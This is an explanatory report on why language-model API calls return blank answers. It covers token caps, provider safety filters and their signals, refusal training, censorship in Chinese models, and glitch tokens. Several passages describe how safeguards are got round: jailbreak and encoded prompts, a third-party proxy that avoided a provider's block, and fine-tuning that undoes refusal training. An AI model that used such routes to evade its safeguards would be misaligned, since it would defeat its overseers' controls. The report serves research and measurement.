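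The 42 blanks came from 28 questions, so 14 questions must have produced a blank in both versions. If the blanks had been spread at random, about four questions would have done so. This suggests that the length of the reasoning depended heavily on the question. O'Hare reran both versions of all 28 questions with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Only three questions still had a blank in one version, and O'Hare left them out of the analysis.

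The losses were worse in a follow-up experiment on the 57 most specialized questions, in which O'Hare tested several versions of the added text. With the cap still at 1,536, between 36% and 50% of the replies for each version were blank. O'Hare later repeated the experiment with a cap of 4,096 and one retry at 8,192, and the losses fell to between 1.8% and 5.4%. The later experiment included one more version of the text but used the same model and questions, so the higher cap is by far the most likely reason for the improvement.

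How much room a cap leaves for an answer also depends on the model. In another part of the study, O'Hare sent 510 questions to ten models through commercial APIs with a cap of 2,048 tokens, and chose low reasoning effort for models that can't switch reasoning off. GLM-4.6 had 174 truncated replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 16, and the other eight had none. O'Hare doesn't say how many of these were blank. Using the same cap for every model in a comparison penalizes the ones that write or reason at greater length.

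Blank replies caused by the token cap can also be very rare. Verma asked nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic to return data in a fixed format, and software checked each reply against the format's rules. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed the check, and only one of those was empty. It came from Claude Sonnet 5 and had used 4,096 output tokens, the cap Verma had set for Anthropic's models.

Verma hadn't logged the stop reason, so the cause is inferred, but the token count is strong evidence for it because it matched the cap exactly. A model that ends its turn at once uses two or three tokens, and if a filter or a parser had removed a finished answer, an exact match would be quite a coincidence. Verma's software recorded the blank as a parsing error because an empty string isn't valid JSON, the data format Verma had asked for. That label suggests a problem with the reply's format rather than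 the cap, so the cause would have been very hard to find without the token count.

### Reasoning that never ends

A higher cap helps only if the reasoning would eventually finish. The MiniMax M2.5 calls that got stuck repeating one paragraph probably would never have finished, so raising the cap would only have made the blank answers more expensive. The 27 blank calls used at least 880,000 tokens.

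As in O'Hare's study, the blank answers weren't spread evenly. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* gave each model 300 editing tasks in several versions, and MiniMax got stuck in a loop on every version of one coding task. Rerunning the calls at temperature 1 produced answers for most of them, but two still failed in three separate attempts.

The same project had a more ordinary problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached a cap of 4,096 tokens in at least one reply for 122 of its 1,800 prompts. The researchers got a complete answer to every prompt by retrying with a cap of 16,384 and, for three that remained, with the provider's default limit. The stop reason was `length` for both models, so it couldn't show which remedy would work. If the provider returns the reasoning, repeated text in it shows that the model is stuck in a loop. Otherwise, a retry at a much higher cap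 usually distinguishes a loop from reasoning that is merely long, because long reasoning will finish.

### Languages that need more tokens

The cap counts tokens, but people usually estimate an answer's length in words, and the number of tokens per word varies between languages. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) asked five models 70 questions in English and Norwegian and requested answers in each language. Three models had a cap of 1,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Haiku had 2,000, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used its default settings. Most of these were older models without separate reasoning, so a cap that was too low cut answers short rather than removing them.

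Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions averaged 345 words, compared with 428 for English answers to English questions. But the Norwegian answers used more tokens (804 versus 614), because the tokenizer Nguyen and colleagues used for counting splits Norwegian words into more pieces. At those rates, 1,000 tokens hold about 700 words of English but only about 430 of Norwegian.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't log the stop reasons either, so they looked for replies that ended without final punctuation. They found 110, of which 69% were in Norwegian, although only half of the requests asked for Norwegian. Missing punctuation is an imperfect measure of truncation. Claude wrote 21 of the 110, but its answers averaged under 200 words in the conditions for which Nguyen and colleagues report each model's length, far below its cap of 2,000 tokens. Many of those 21 may have ended with a list item that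 had no period. Of the 89 replies from other models, 65% were in Norwegian, so the pattern doesn't depend on Claude.

The same difference could cause blank answers with a reasoning model. If the model reasons in the language of the question, R grows along with A, and a cap that works for the English version of a benchmark may leave many of the Norwegian answers blank. A researcher could easily mistake those blanks for poor knowledge of Norwegian.

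### How high to set the cap

OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first using its reasoning models, then adjusting that amount once the usual number of reasoning tokens is known. That is about 16 times O'Hare's first cap and six times Verma's. Since a blank reply shows only that R reached the cap, a pilot run needs a cap high enough for nearly all answers to finish. The final cap can then be set well above the largest R + A in the pilot, to leave room for harder questions and other languages.

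A high cap doesn't cost anything by itself. According to *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, the cap is an upper limit, not a prepaid amount, so a reply that uses 900 tokens costs the same under a cap of 1,000 as under one of 25,000. The exception is a model stuck in a loop, which will use all the tokens the cap allows, so it makes sense to limit retries.

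The other common remedy is to lower the reasoning effort, which fixed the blanks for the GPT-5 Nano user who had raised the cap without success. This may be the better choice for an application, since it also saves money and time. In a benchmark, it changes what is being measured, because the model may do worse on hard questions when it reasons less. Raising the cap is usually the first thing to try, because it leaves the model's reasoning unchanged and tests whether the cap caused the blank.

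## How do filters outside the model remove an answer?

A filter outside the model can block the prompt before the model runs, or remove an answer the model has already written. What remains in the reply depends mostly on when the filter acts.

If an output filter checks an answer only once it is complete, the user may have to pay for text that never arrives. In a streamed reply, the user may receive the beginning of the answer before the filter blocks the rest. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial text from a blocked reply, and a harness that does so may store an empty string.

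Input and output filters also behave differently when a researcher repeats a prompt. Let b be the probability that the input filter blocks the prompt, and c(a) the probability that the output filter blocks a particular answer a. Then, summing over all the answers the model might give:

P(blank | prompt) = b + (1 − b) × Σ P(a | prompt) × c(a)

The prompt is the same on every run, so b is usually close to 0 or 1. The answers vary at temperature 1, so the output filter may block only some of them. If 30% of the likely answers contain a passage that the filter blocks, about 30% of runs come back blank. A stop token with a probability of 0.30 at the first step would give the same rate of blank answers.

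Two code samples in Google's *Safety and content filters* show how much filtering can vary for the same prompt. Both use the strictest filter settings, tell Gemini 2.5 Flash to be as mean as possible, and ask it for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. In the Python sample, the filter gives the answer a harassment score of 0.72 and blocks it. In the Go sample, the answer scores 0.0003 and gets through. Google doesn't explain the difference, but the model giving a different answer each time could explain it.

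### Google's filters

In Google's older API, the reply shows whether a filter blocked the prompt or the answer. According to Google's *Process blocked responses*, if the prompt was blocked, the reply has no candidate and gives a reason in the `promptFeedback` field. If the answer was blocked, the reply has a candidate with a finish reason but no content, and `promptFeedback` is unset.

The token counts are less helpful, because they can leave out an answer that the model generated and the filter then blocked. Google gives a sample reply in which the filter blocked an answer for dangerous content, and it lists 38 prompt tokens and 38 tokens in total.

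Users can adjust some of Google's filters, namely those for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. These filters score each answer for the probability and severity of harm, and the user sets the score at which they block it. Since Gemini 2.5 Flash, they have blocked nothing by default. Google's cloud service normally uses both scores, while Google's *Safety settings* describes filters in the Gemini API that use only the probability. The same threshold can therefore give different results in the two services.

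Turning these filters off doesn't rule out a block, because Google also has filters that users can't change. In the cloud service, they cover child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that built-in protections cover. Google also has a finish reason, `BLOCKLIST`, for answers that contain forbidden terms.

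The finish reason `RECITATION` means that a filter stopped an answer because it might repeat existing material too closely. Harmless benchmarks can trigger it, such as one that asks for a famous passage word for word or for the text of a scanned page. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user transcribing documents kept triggering the filter despite having the rights to them. Stating this in the prompt and describing the task as text recognition didn't help. That makes sense if the filter only looks for matching text, since a match doesn't show who owns the rights.

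Unsupported languages can also cause blanks. Google mentions them in its description of `OTHER`, as a reason both for blocking a prompt and for stopping an answer. In a multilingual benchmark, a blank marked `OTHER` may be due to the question's language rather than its content.

Google's newer Interactions API returns an error instead of a blank answer when a filter blocks the prompt or the answer. The request fails with an HTTP 400 error and a code, or with an error event if the reply is streaming. Google says the codes `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` and `blocklist` refer to the prompt, while `safety` can refer to either the prompt or the answer. Google's recitation and language restrictions have separate codes.

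Research data may contain both kinds of reply, because the older API still works. If a project switches to the newer API partway through, its blank answers may disappear and its errors increase, even though the filters block just as much as before.

### Anthropic's "refusal"

Anthropic's API returns a successful reply with the stop reason `refusal` when one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocks a request. In Anthropic's example of a block before any output, the content list is empty and the usage record shows 412 input tokens and 0 output tokens. Blank replies from Claude with the stop reason `end_turn` use two or three output tokens.

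A field called `stop_details` gives the policy category and a short explanation. Some harmless work can also trigger the classifiers:

| Category | What the classifier looks for | Harmless work that may trigger it | Billed if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Help with malware or exploits | Ordinary security work | No |
| `bio` | Help with biological harm | Life sciences research | Yes |
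| `frontier_llm` | Help with building competing AI models | Machine learning research | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Requests to write out the model's internal reasoning | Prompts with a scratchpad section | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other breaches of the usage policy | Various | No |

The category can also be null if the block doesn't fit any of the five. Anthropic bills for some blocks that produce no text, but only in categories where it has measured few false positives. It does this to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The usage record lists the tokens whether or not Anthropic bills for them.

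Many benchmarks ask a model to write its reasoning in a marked section before it answers, which can trigger the classifier under the `reasoning_extraction` category. A JSON field called "reasoning" or a tool description that asks for a running log of the model's thoughts can also trigger it. Answers to ordinary arithmetic problems could therefore come back blank because of the format the benchmark asks for. Anthropic's models can still explain an answer briefly, and the API can return a summary of the reasoning separately.

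Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes between a classifier's block, which has the stop reason `refusal`, and a refusal by the model, which arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's general guide describes this stop reason as Claude declining, but another of its guides uses a better name, "classifier block". If a researcher counts replies marked `refusal` to find out how often Claude declines, the count will include the classifiers' blocks and leave out the refusals that Claude wrote.

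In September 2025, Anthropic planned to extend this stop reason to other kinds of refusal, and it says it is still consolidating its refusal handling around it. But its current documentation lists the model's own refusals as ordinary text.

These blocks are easy to miss. In a batch job, Anthropic marks a blocked request as "succeeded". In Managed Agents, its service for running agent sessions, a blocked turn can have the stop reason `end_turn`, so software has to check `stop_details` as well. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that one route through its own harness, which works with several providers, mislabeled a reply with a refusal field as an empty response and sent the request again. Anthropic warns that resending a blocked request to the same model usually leads to another block.

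API users can also have Anthropic pass a blocked request to another Claude model. The reply then contains text and a normal stop reason, and its `model` field names the model that answered. Later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour. This option is useful in an application, but in a benchmark it would credit one model with another's answers. It is off by default.

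### Microsoft Azure and OpenAI

OpenAI's models are also available through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which adds its own filters. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists four categories of harm (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm), each with the levels safe, low, medium and high. By default, the filters act on prompts and answers rated medium or high. Optional filters detect attempts to get around the safeguards and known text or code.

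According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, when the filter blocks a prompt, the API returns an HTTP 400 error with the code `content_filter`. When it blocks an answer, the request still succeeds, but the reply has `content_filter` as the finish reason and normally no text, although a long answer may occasionally come back in part. If the user asked for several answers to one prompt, the filter may block one and let the others through.

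Azure also returns annotations, which give the severity in each category and whether the filter removed anything. For the optional filters, the annotations show whether there was a match rather than how severe it was. Users can set some of these filters to annotate content without blocking it, so `detected` can be true while `filtered` is false. A researcher who treats every detection as a block would then count too many blocks.

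Streaming on Azure works in two ways. By default, the service buffers part of the answer and checks it before sending it, so the user never receives text that the filter would block. Microsoft's *Content streaming* also describes an option to send each token immediately and check it afterwards. The signal to stop arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the model produces part of the song before the filter for known text ends the reply. Microsoft charges for the prompt and for all tokens generated before the block.

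With the second option, annotations can arrive after the chunk that ends the answer, so the last chunk may not contain the stop reason. In one of Microsoft's examples, the finish reason is `stop` in one chunk and null in the last. A harness that keeps only the value from the last chunk would record null instead of `stop`.

If Azure's filter is down or takes too long, Microsoft sends the answer unfiltered and includes an error in the annotations. A prompt that returned a blank answer on Monday may therefore return text on Tuesday, even though neither the model nor the filter settings have changed.

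OpenAI's own API also uses `content_filter`, but the category annotations are an Azure feature, so someone who uses OpenAI directly may learn that a filter removed the answer but not what triggered it.

| API | Block before any output | Block during or after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Google, older | `promptFeedback` with a reason, no candidate | Candidate with a finish reason but no content |
| Google, newer | HTTP 400 error with a code | HTTP 400 error with a code, or an error event in a stream |
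| Anthropic | `refusal`, no content | `refusal`, possibly with partial text |
| Azure | HTTP 400 error with the code `content_filter` | `content_filter`, usually no text unless streamed |

### How BELLS-O identified the blocks

Sometimes the empty replies are a researcher's only evidence. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems for detecting harmful content. Some were small classifiers built for this purpose, and others were general models, including three Claude models, asked to label each prompt as harmful or harmless. One part of the study used 21,277 prompts, many of them jailbreaks, which are designed to get a model to do something it would normally decline.

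Claude often returned nothing for these prompts. Waibl and colleagues didn't save the stop reasons in this part of the study, so they treated every empty reply from a Claude model as a block by Anthropic's classifiers. In their other runs, replies with the stop reason `refusal` had been empty.

They counted each block as a "harmful" label because the provider had made a judgment about the content. They excluded refusals that the model wrote in words, since these contained no label. This choice had a large effect on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that a system marks as harmful:

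| Model | Blocks in 21,277 prompts | Blocks on harmless prompts | False-positive rate on jailbreak sets with blocks | Without blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4,099 | 278 | 25.6% | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3,968 | 266 | 14.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate is almost twice Haiku's with blocks included, but less than half of Haiku's without them. A company that wants to use Sonnet 4.6 as a filter should count the blocks, because it would encounter them in use. Someone measuring how well the model tells harmful prompts from harmless ones should leave them out, because the model didn't provide a label.

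It is plausible but not certain that every empty reply was blocked, because Claude can also end its turn before writing anything. Haiku provides some evidence against early stopping as the explanation. It had the same task and returned no empty replies, so the prompts didn't generally make Claude models stop at once. But Haiku is a different model, so the two Sonnets may still have ended their turns early.

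The share of empty replies is also surprisingly high. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, that model's filters target only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only about a tenth of the harmful prompts in the two largest sets concern such weapons, but Sonnet 4.5 returned empty replies to 22% of all harmful prompts. Either the filters blocked many prompts outside their target, or some of the empty replies had another cause.

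Results for encoded text support the first explanation. Waibl and colleagues converted 100 harmless prompts into codes such as Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The false-positive rate was 92% for Sonnet 4.5, 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and zero for Haiku 4.5. These rates count both blocked prompts and the models' own wrong labels, so the Sonnets may have mislabeled some of the prompts themselves. But a filter that reacts to encoded text, whatever it contains, would explain the difference well. Saving the stop reason would have shown whether this explanation is correct.

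### False positives

Even when a filter is fairly accurate, most of the prompts it blocks can be harmless, because harmful prompts are rare in ordinary use. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would block 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so more than nine out of ten blocks would be mistakes.

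These rates are realistic for a good filter. The best prompt-checking system in Waibl and colleagues' study caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones, but with so small a sample, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 1.3%. Unusual wording makes mistakes much more common. Every dedicated jailbreak detector had an average false-positive rate above 25% on harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak.

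Filters also block ordinary text by mistake. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a user describes a French chatbot that was supposed to ask people whether they preferred the formal or informal word for "you". Azure's filter blocked the text as sexual content of medium severity, the lowest level that the default settings block.

Text that the user didn't write may also trigger a filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. In a benchmark that lets a model search the web, a harmless question could therefore produce a blank because of a page the search returned.

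### Why one company's models have different filters

Anthropic matches its safeguards to what each model can do, because it judges the danger of a request partly by how much the model could help with it. Its Fable models are very capable in cybersecurity and biology, so it blocks a wide range of requests to them in those fields and may let a less capable Claude model answer instead.

A prompt can get a blank answer from a company's strongest model and a full answer from a weaker one. If a classifier blocked the prompt before the stronger model ran, the blank is not evidence that the model was more cautious or less able to answer, though a researcher who saw only the text might conclude either.

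Google's adjustable filters also vary by model. Google doesn't change them for a model it has already released, but may use a different version for the next one. On Azure, customers can set different filters for each deployment, which is their own installation of a model. Two research groups can therefore test the same model on Azure with different filters, and their results will be hard to compare unless they publish the settings.

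The systems around a model can also change while its name stays the same. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with runs from about six months earlier and found that some systems had changed, apparently because of the providers. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 7.8 percentage points more of the harmful answers, and its false-positive rate on prompts rose from 16.0% to 20.3%. The researchers think the company had probably updated it.

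### The case for filters, and their cost

The main argument for filters is that training a model to decline doesn't always work. A model may follow a harmful request if the wording is unusual enough, but an output filter can still stop the answer. Filters can also be quick and cheap. The best system for checking prompts in BELLS-O took 0.19 seconds per prompt and cost about 13 cents per 1,000 prompts.

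The argument for filtering the most capable models is that filters allow companies to release them. Anthropic says people could misuse Fable's abilities for large-scale cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that the filters let it offer most of the model's other abilities to the public. If the alternative is to keep the model from the public, wrongly blocking some requests is a fairly small drawback. The argument is weaker if a narrower filter would prevent nearly as much harm. Anthropic describes its current filters as intentionally broad and is trying to make them more precise. Filters for known text have a more commercial purpose. Microsoft may require customers to use its filter for known code if they want the company's protection against copyright claims.

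Much of the burden falls on people doing legitimate work in the blocked fields. Anthropic doesn't recommend the Fable models for professional biology research or drug development, because the filters block a large share of questions that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Users may also have to pay for blocked requests.

Researchers also can't see what the model would have written. If a filter blocks a prompt about viruses, the model might have given a dangerous answer, a harmless one or a polite refusal, and the blank looks the same in each case. This is a particular problem for safety researchers, because the filters remove the answers to many of the prompts they study. A test through the public API then measures the model and its filters together. That is the right way to find out what the public can get from the product, but it can't show how safe the model would be without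 the filters.

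## Can refusal training make a model fall silent?

Even without a filter, a model may decline a request because its developer trained it to. This training normally makes blank answers less likely, because it teaches the model to begin refusals with particular words. Researchers have built models that decline by stopping before they write anything, but only as experiments.

### How a model learns to decline

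Developers usually start with examples. Some pair a harmful request with a written refusal, and training makes that refusal a more probable reply. For a prompt x and a target answer with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training minimizes this loss:

−[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

The first term depends only on the opening token. Suppose that before training, the model responds to some harmful prompt with a probability of 0.10 for "I" as the opening token and 0.05 for the stop token. If training on examples that start with "I cannot" raises the probability of "I" to 0.95 and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the stop token's falls to about 0.003. Each example also ends with the stop token, but training on it raises that token's probability after the refusal, not at the start.

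*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues suggesting that a model often gives safe replies to around 95% of toxic prompts when only about 5% of its training examples are refusals.

Developers typically add preference training, in which people or another model rate whole answers and the model learns to produce the higher-rated ones. A polite refusal presumably rates higher than an empty reply, so this stage should also teach the model to refuse in words.

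Measurements on small open models fit this account. According to *SDialog* (2025), Llama 3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply to harmful requests, so the stop token averaged at most 0.05. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", averaging only 0.26. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that "I" opened most refusals by Llama-3.1-8B and almost none of its other answers, which mostly began with "The" or "To".

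### Refusals a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training largely affects how a response begins. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a version of Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. On harmful answers, the trained models' next-token probabilities differed from those of their base versions far more at the first few positions than later on.

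The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned from ordinary text how such a sentence continues, so refusal training can get most of its effect by changing how answers begin.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training stops there. People who write examples don't naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In preference training, the model gets scores only for answers it writes itself, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely reaches the later positions where harmful text would lower its score.

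Refusal training affects the first token, which also determines whether an answer is blank. In these models, it shifted the first token's probability toward words rather than the stop token. Further training could change that quickly. After six training updates on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. Faulty training data might raise the stop token's probability just as fast, although Qi and colleagues didn't test this.

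Newer methods also affect tokens later in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. At positions 20 to 100, suppression averaged 9.0 with its staged method and 3.3 with a standard preference method. This matters if the model has already begun a harmful answer, but it has little bearing on blank answers.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) is more relevant to blank answers. The researchers inserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn partway through an answer. The model's internal state at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless content much more clearly than its state at the answer's latest word. The same tokens come just before every answer, so a model may have the information it needs to decline before it writes anything, but how it uses that information depends on its training.

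*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that a reasoning model could decide to refuse at any point in its reasoning. If it then refused by ending its answer immediately, the token count for the blank reply would still include its reasoning, so a large count doesn't rule out an early stop in the answer.

### How training could produce a blank

The most direct way to make a model fall silent would be to train it on empty answers. The target then consists only of the stop token, and the loss becomes −log P(stop token first | x). Empty answers do seem to get into training data, since *Socio-Foundation* (2026) lists them among seven reasons for removing an example. A developer who collected answers from another company's API, where a filter had emptied some of them, could end up with harmful prompts paired with empty answers, though this is not a documented case.

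The closest documented case involves R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) studied its replies to politically sensitive questions about China. R1 normally writes its reasoning between two markers, but on these questions it often left the space between them empty, then gave a written answer.

Naseh and colleagues also tested how easily another model picks up this behavior. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples and added up to 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan, which contained an answer but no reasoning. With all 30, about 3% of the training examples, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to skip the reasoning on unrelated science questions, though it still answered them. Training on 30 blank answers might similarly teach a model to return blank answers,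 but this experiment didn't test that.

Rewards can also favor blank answers. In GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, the model writes several answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. Suppose all four answers to a hard problem are wrong, and the developer subtracts 0.001 from the reward per token to discourage long answers. If the answers are 400, 300, 200 and 1 tokens long, and the 1-token answer is blank, their advantages are about −1.2, −0.5, 0.2 and 1.5. Training therefore reinforces the blank answer most. A safety reward that only penalized harmful text would have a similar flaw, because a blank answer contains no harmful text.

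Training runs have come close to making a model fall silent. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that length penalties frequently lead to a collapse in which answer length and accuracy both drop suddenly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a coding run in which outputs shrank to about four tokens because the task was so hard that almost every attempt earned zero. Neither work describes complete silence, and neither collapse came from refusal training.

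The stop token could also become too probable in general. *Cliff* (2026) points out that an answer's length depends on that token's probability at each position. Training that shortens answers might therefore also raise its probability at the first position, particularly since the same token ends answers of every length.

Some researchers deliberately train models to stay silent. *DiscussLLM* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to follow a group discussion and to output a "silent" token and stop whenever it had nothing to add. *When2Speak* (2026) warns that a model trained on realistic group-chat data may learn to be silent too often, because an assistant in a group chat should stay quiet most of the time.

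Of these projects, only *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used silence as a refusal. It worked with diffusion language models, which start with a row of masked positions and fill them in any order. The researchers masked random tokens in harmful answers and trained the model to put the stop token in each masked position. On safe answers, the model learned to restore the original tokens. At the first step, the software can check the stop token's probability in the leftmost masked position and, if it is above a threshold, end the reply with no output. This made refusals up to 19.3 times faster.

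A2D training cut LLaDA's average rate of harmful answers across five kinds of test from 60.2% to 6.8%, and it caused no refusals in a set of harmless requests that look unsafe. So a developer can train a model to refuse without writing anything, and might do so for speed. But most commercial chat models write from left to right, and Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their models' refusals as text.

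### Refusals in a separate field

A harness can still miss that text if it reads only the `content` field. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that makes a reply follow a JSON format chosen by the user. A refusal may not fit the format, so OpenAI puts it in a separate `refusal` field. Cloudflare's schema for this type of reply allows `content` to be null while `refusal` contains a full sentence.

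OpenAI's code samples show how easily a program can miss the refusal. One raises the error "The response did not contain JSON output" whenever `content` is empty, without checking for a refusal. According to a comment in another, the explanation will be in `content`, but the code below it prints `refusal`. In the newer Responses API, the refusal is a separate type of item within the message, and a streamed refusal has its own events. A harness that collects only text events gets an empty string when the model refuses.

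A model can refuse a request even when the `refusal` field is empty. In *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user found that the model could apologize inside the requested JSON while `refusal` stayed null. When the format allowed only a whole number, the model returned a word count of 0, which a benchmark would probably score as a wrong answer.

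### In the weights or in the service?

A researcher can run a model without the provider's filters if its weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public. If the model still refuses, the cause must be the weights or the researcher's own setup. If it no longer refuses, the refusal probably came from the provider's service, as long as the prompt, chat template and sampling settings were the same.

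Chinese models are useful for studying this question because many have public weights and their providers must by law block certain political content. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal training is too unreliable to satisfy the law, so providers add filters. They sent 80 queries in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese to five chat websites, five times each, and intercepted the traffic. The services blocked prompts very consistently, but their blocking of answers varied much more between runs. In some cases the model had clearly answered, because a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before the service removed it from the screen.

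Naseh and colleagues provide evidence that R1's censorship comes at least partly from its weights. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models, including GPT-4o, didn't flag as unsafe. R1 gave a stock pro-government answer to 97.3% of them and an explicit refusal to 2.7%. They report that R1 behaves this way even when run privately. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) adds that other groups have removed much of this behavior by editing the weights, which wouldn't affect a provider's filter.

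They then sent the same prompts to related models. DeepSeek-V3, running on Microsoft's cloud, gave stock answers to 12.92% of them and refused 0.48%. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output censored only 0.15% to 0.30% when run locally. These models have different weights from R1, so their lower rates don't show what censorship DeepSeek's service adds.

Running the largest models locally is expensive. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters. A cheaper option is to send the same request by two routes. Spörer (2026) did this in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, giving each of the eight Chinese models 2,967 questions about companies' annual reports.

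| Model | Route | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot, its developer | 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Third-party proxy | 0 on the same 20 questions |
| DeepSeek R1, V3.1 and V3.2 | DeepSeek | 5 each |
| GLM 5 | Zhipu, its developer | 3 |
| GLM-4.7, Qwen3-Max and ERNIE 5.1 | Third-party proxies | 0 |

The proxy sent the Kimi requests to the same Moonshot backend, so the model could answer all 20 questions, and a check on the direct route had blocked them. Eight of the questions were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose report quotes Xi Jinping, but six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing political.

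A proxy doesn't always avoid the filter, though. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reached Qwen3-Max through a gateway, but sensitive prompts about Taiwan returned HTTP 400 errors.

The form of a refusal is a useful clue to its source. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's service can return the error "Content Exists Risk" with R1. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's refusals in English sometimes included an apology, while flagged prompts in Chinese produced an error code. But a refusal in words doesn't always come from the model. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found refusals that appeared to be written in advance by the provider.

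None of these studies reports a model whose weights made it decline by returning nothing, but their methods could have missed some cases. Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that produced a stock answer or a written refusal, so a blank answer would not have counted as censorship.

Outsiders can't make the local comparison for closed models such as Claude and GPT, because the weights are private and every request passes through a service that may have filters. A second host, such as Azure for OpenAI's models, adds its own filters. Researchers therefore depend on the provider's labels, such as the stop reason `refusal` that came with 266 empty replies in one test in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). *GlobeBench* (2026) counted replies with a filter's stop reason separately from 90 others that were empty or had failed. Of those 90, 86 had reached their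 output limit.

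## Can text be lost in the tokenizer, the parser or the client?

A blank answer can come from the software that turns text into tokens and back, rather than from the model's training or the provider's filters. This software can give the model a garbled prompt or lose an answer that the model wrote normally.

### Glitch tokens

A developer usually builds the tokenizer before training the model, and may use different text for each. The tokenizer gives a token to any string that is common enough in its text. The model stores each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which starts out random. Training adjusts the embedding mostly through passages that contain the token. If a string was common in the tokenizer's text but almost absent from the model's, its token's embedding stays nearly untrained, and the model may behave erratically when a prompt contains that token, which researchers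 call a glitch token.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) discovered these tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), they explain that they were grouping similar embeddings and kept finding the same strange strings, whose embeddings lay close to the average for all 50,257 tokens. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When people asked ChatGPT to repeat such strings, it produced evasions, insults or other words. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* found that ChatGPT sometimes treated the usernames among these strings as numbers, perhaps because their owners posted in a forum where people count upwards together. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* suggests that "EStreamFrame" came from the HTML of a web store, and that the developers removed such pages before they trained the model.

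Land and Bartolo made the search more systematic in 2024. They looked for tokens whose embeddings resemble those of tokens known to be unused, then asked the model to repeat each candidate. A model can easily repeat a token it has learned, so a failure is good evidence that the token is under-trained.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 182,517 tokens from three tokenizers. The models had to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. They found 7,895 glitch tokens, about 4%. When they asked an older OpenAI model about the game studio Nitrome, it gave a sensible answer. When they deleted a space, so that the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", the model wrote about curry.

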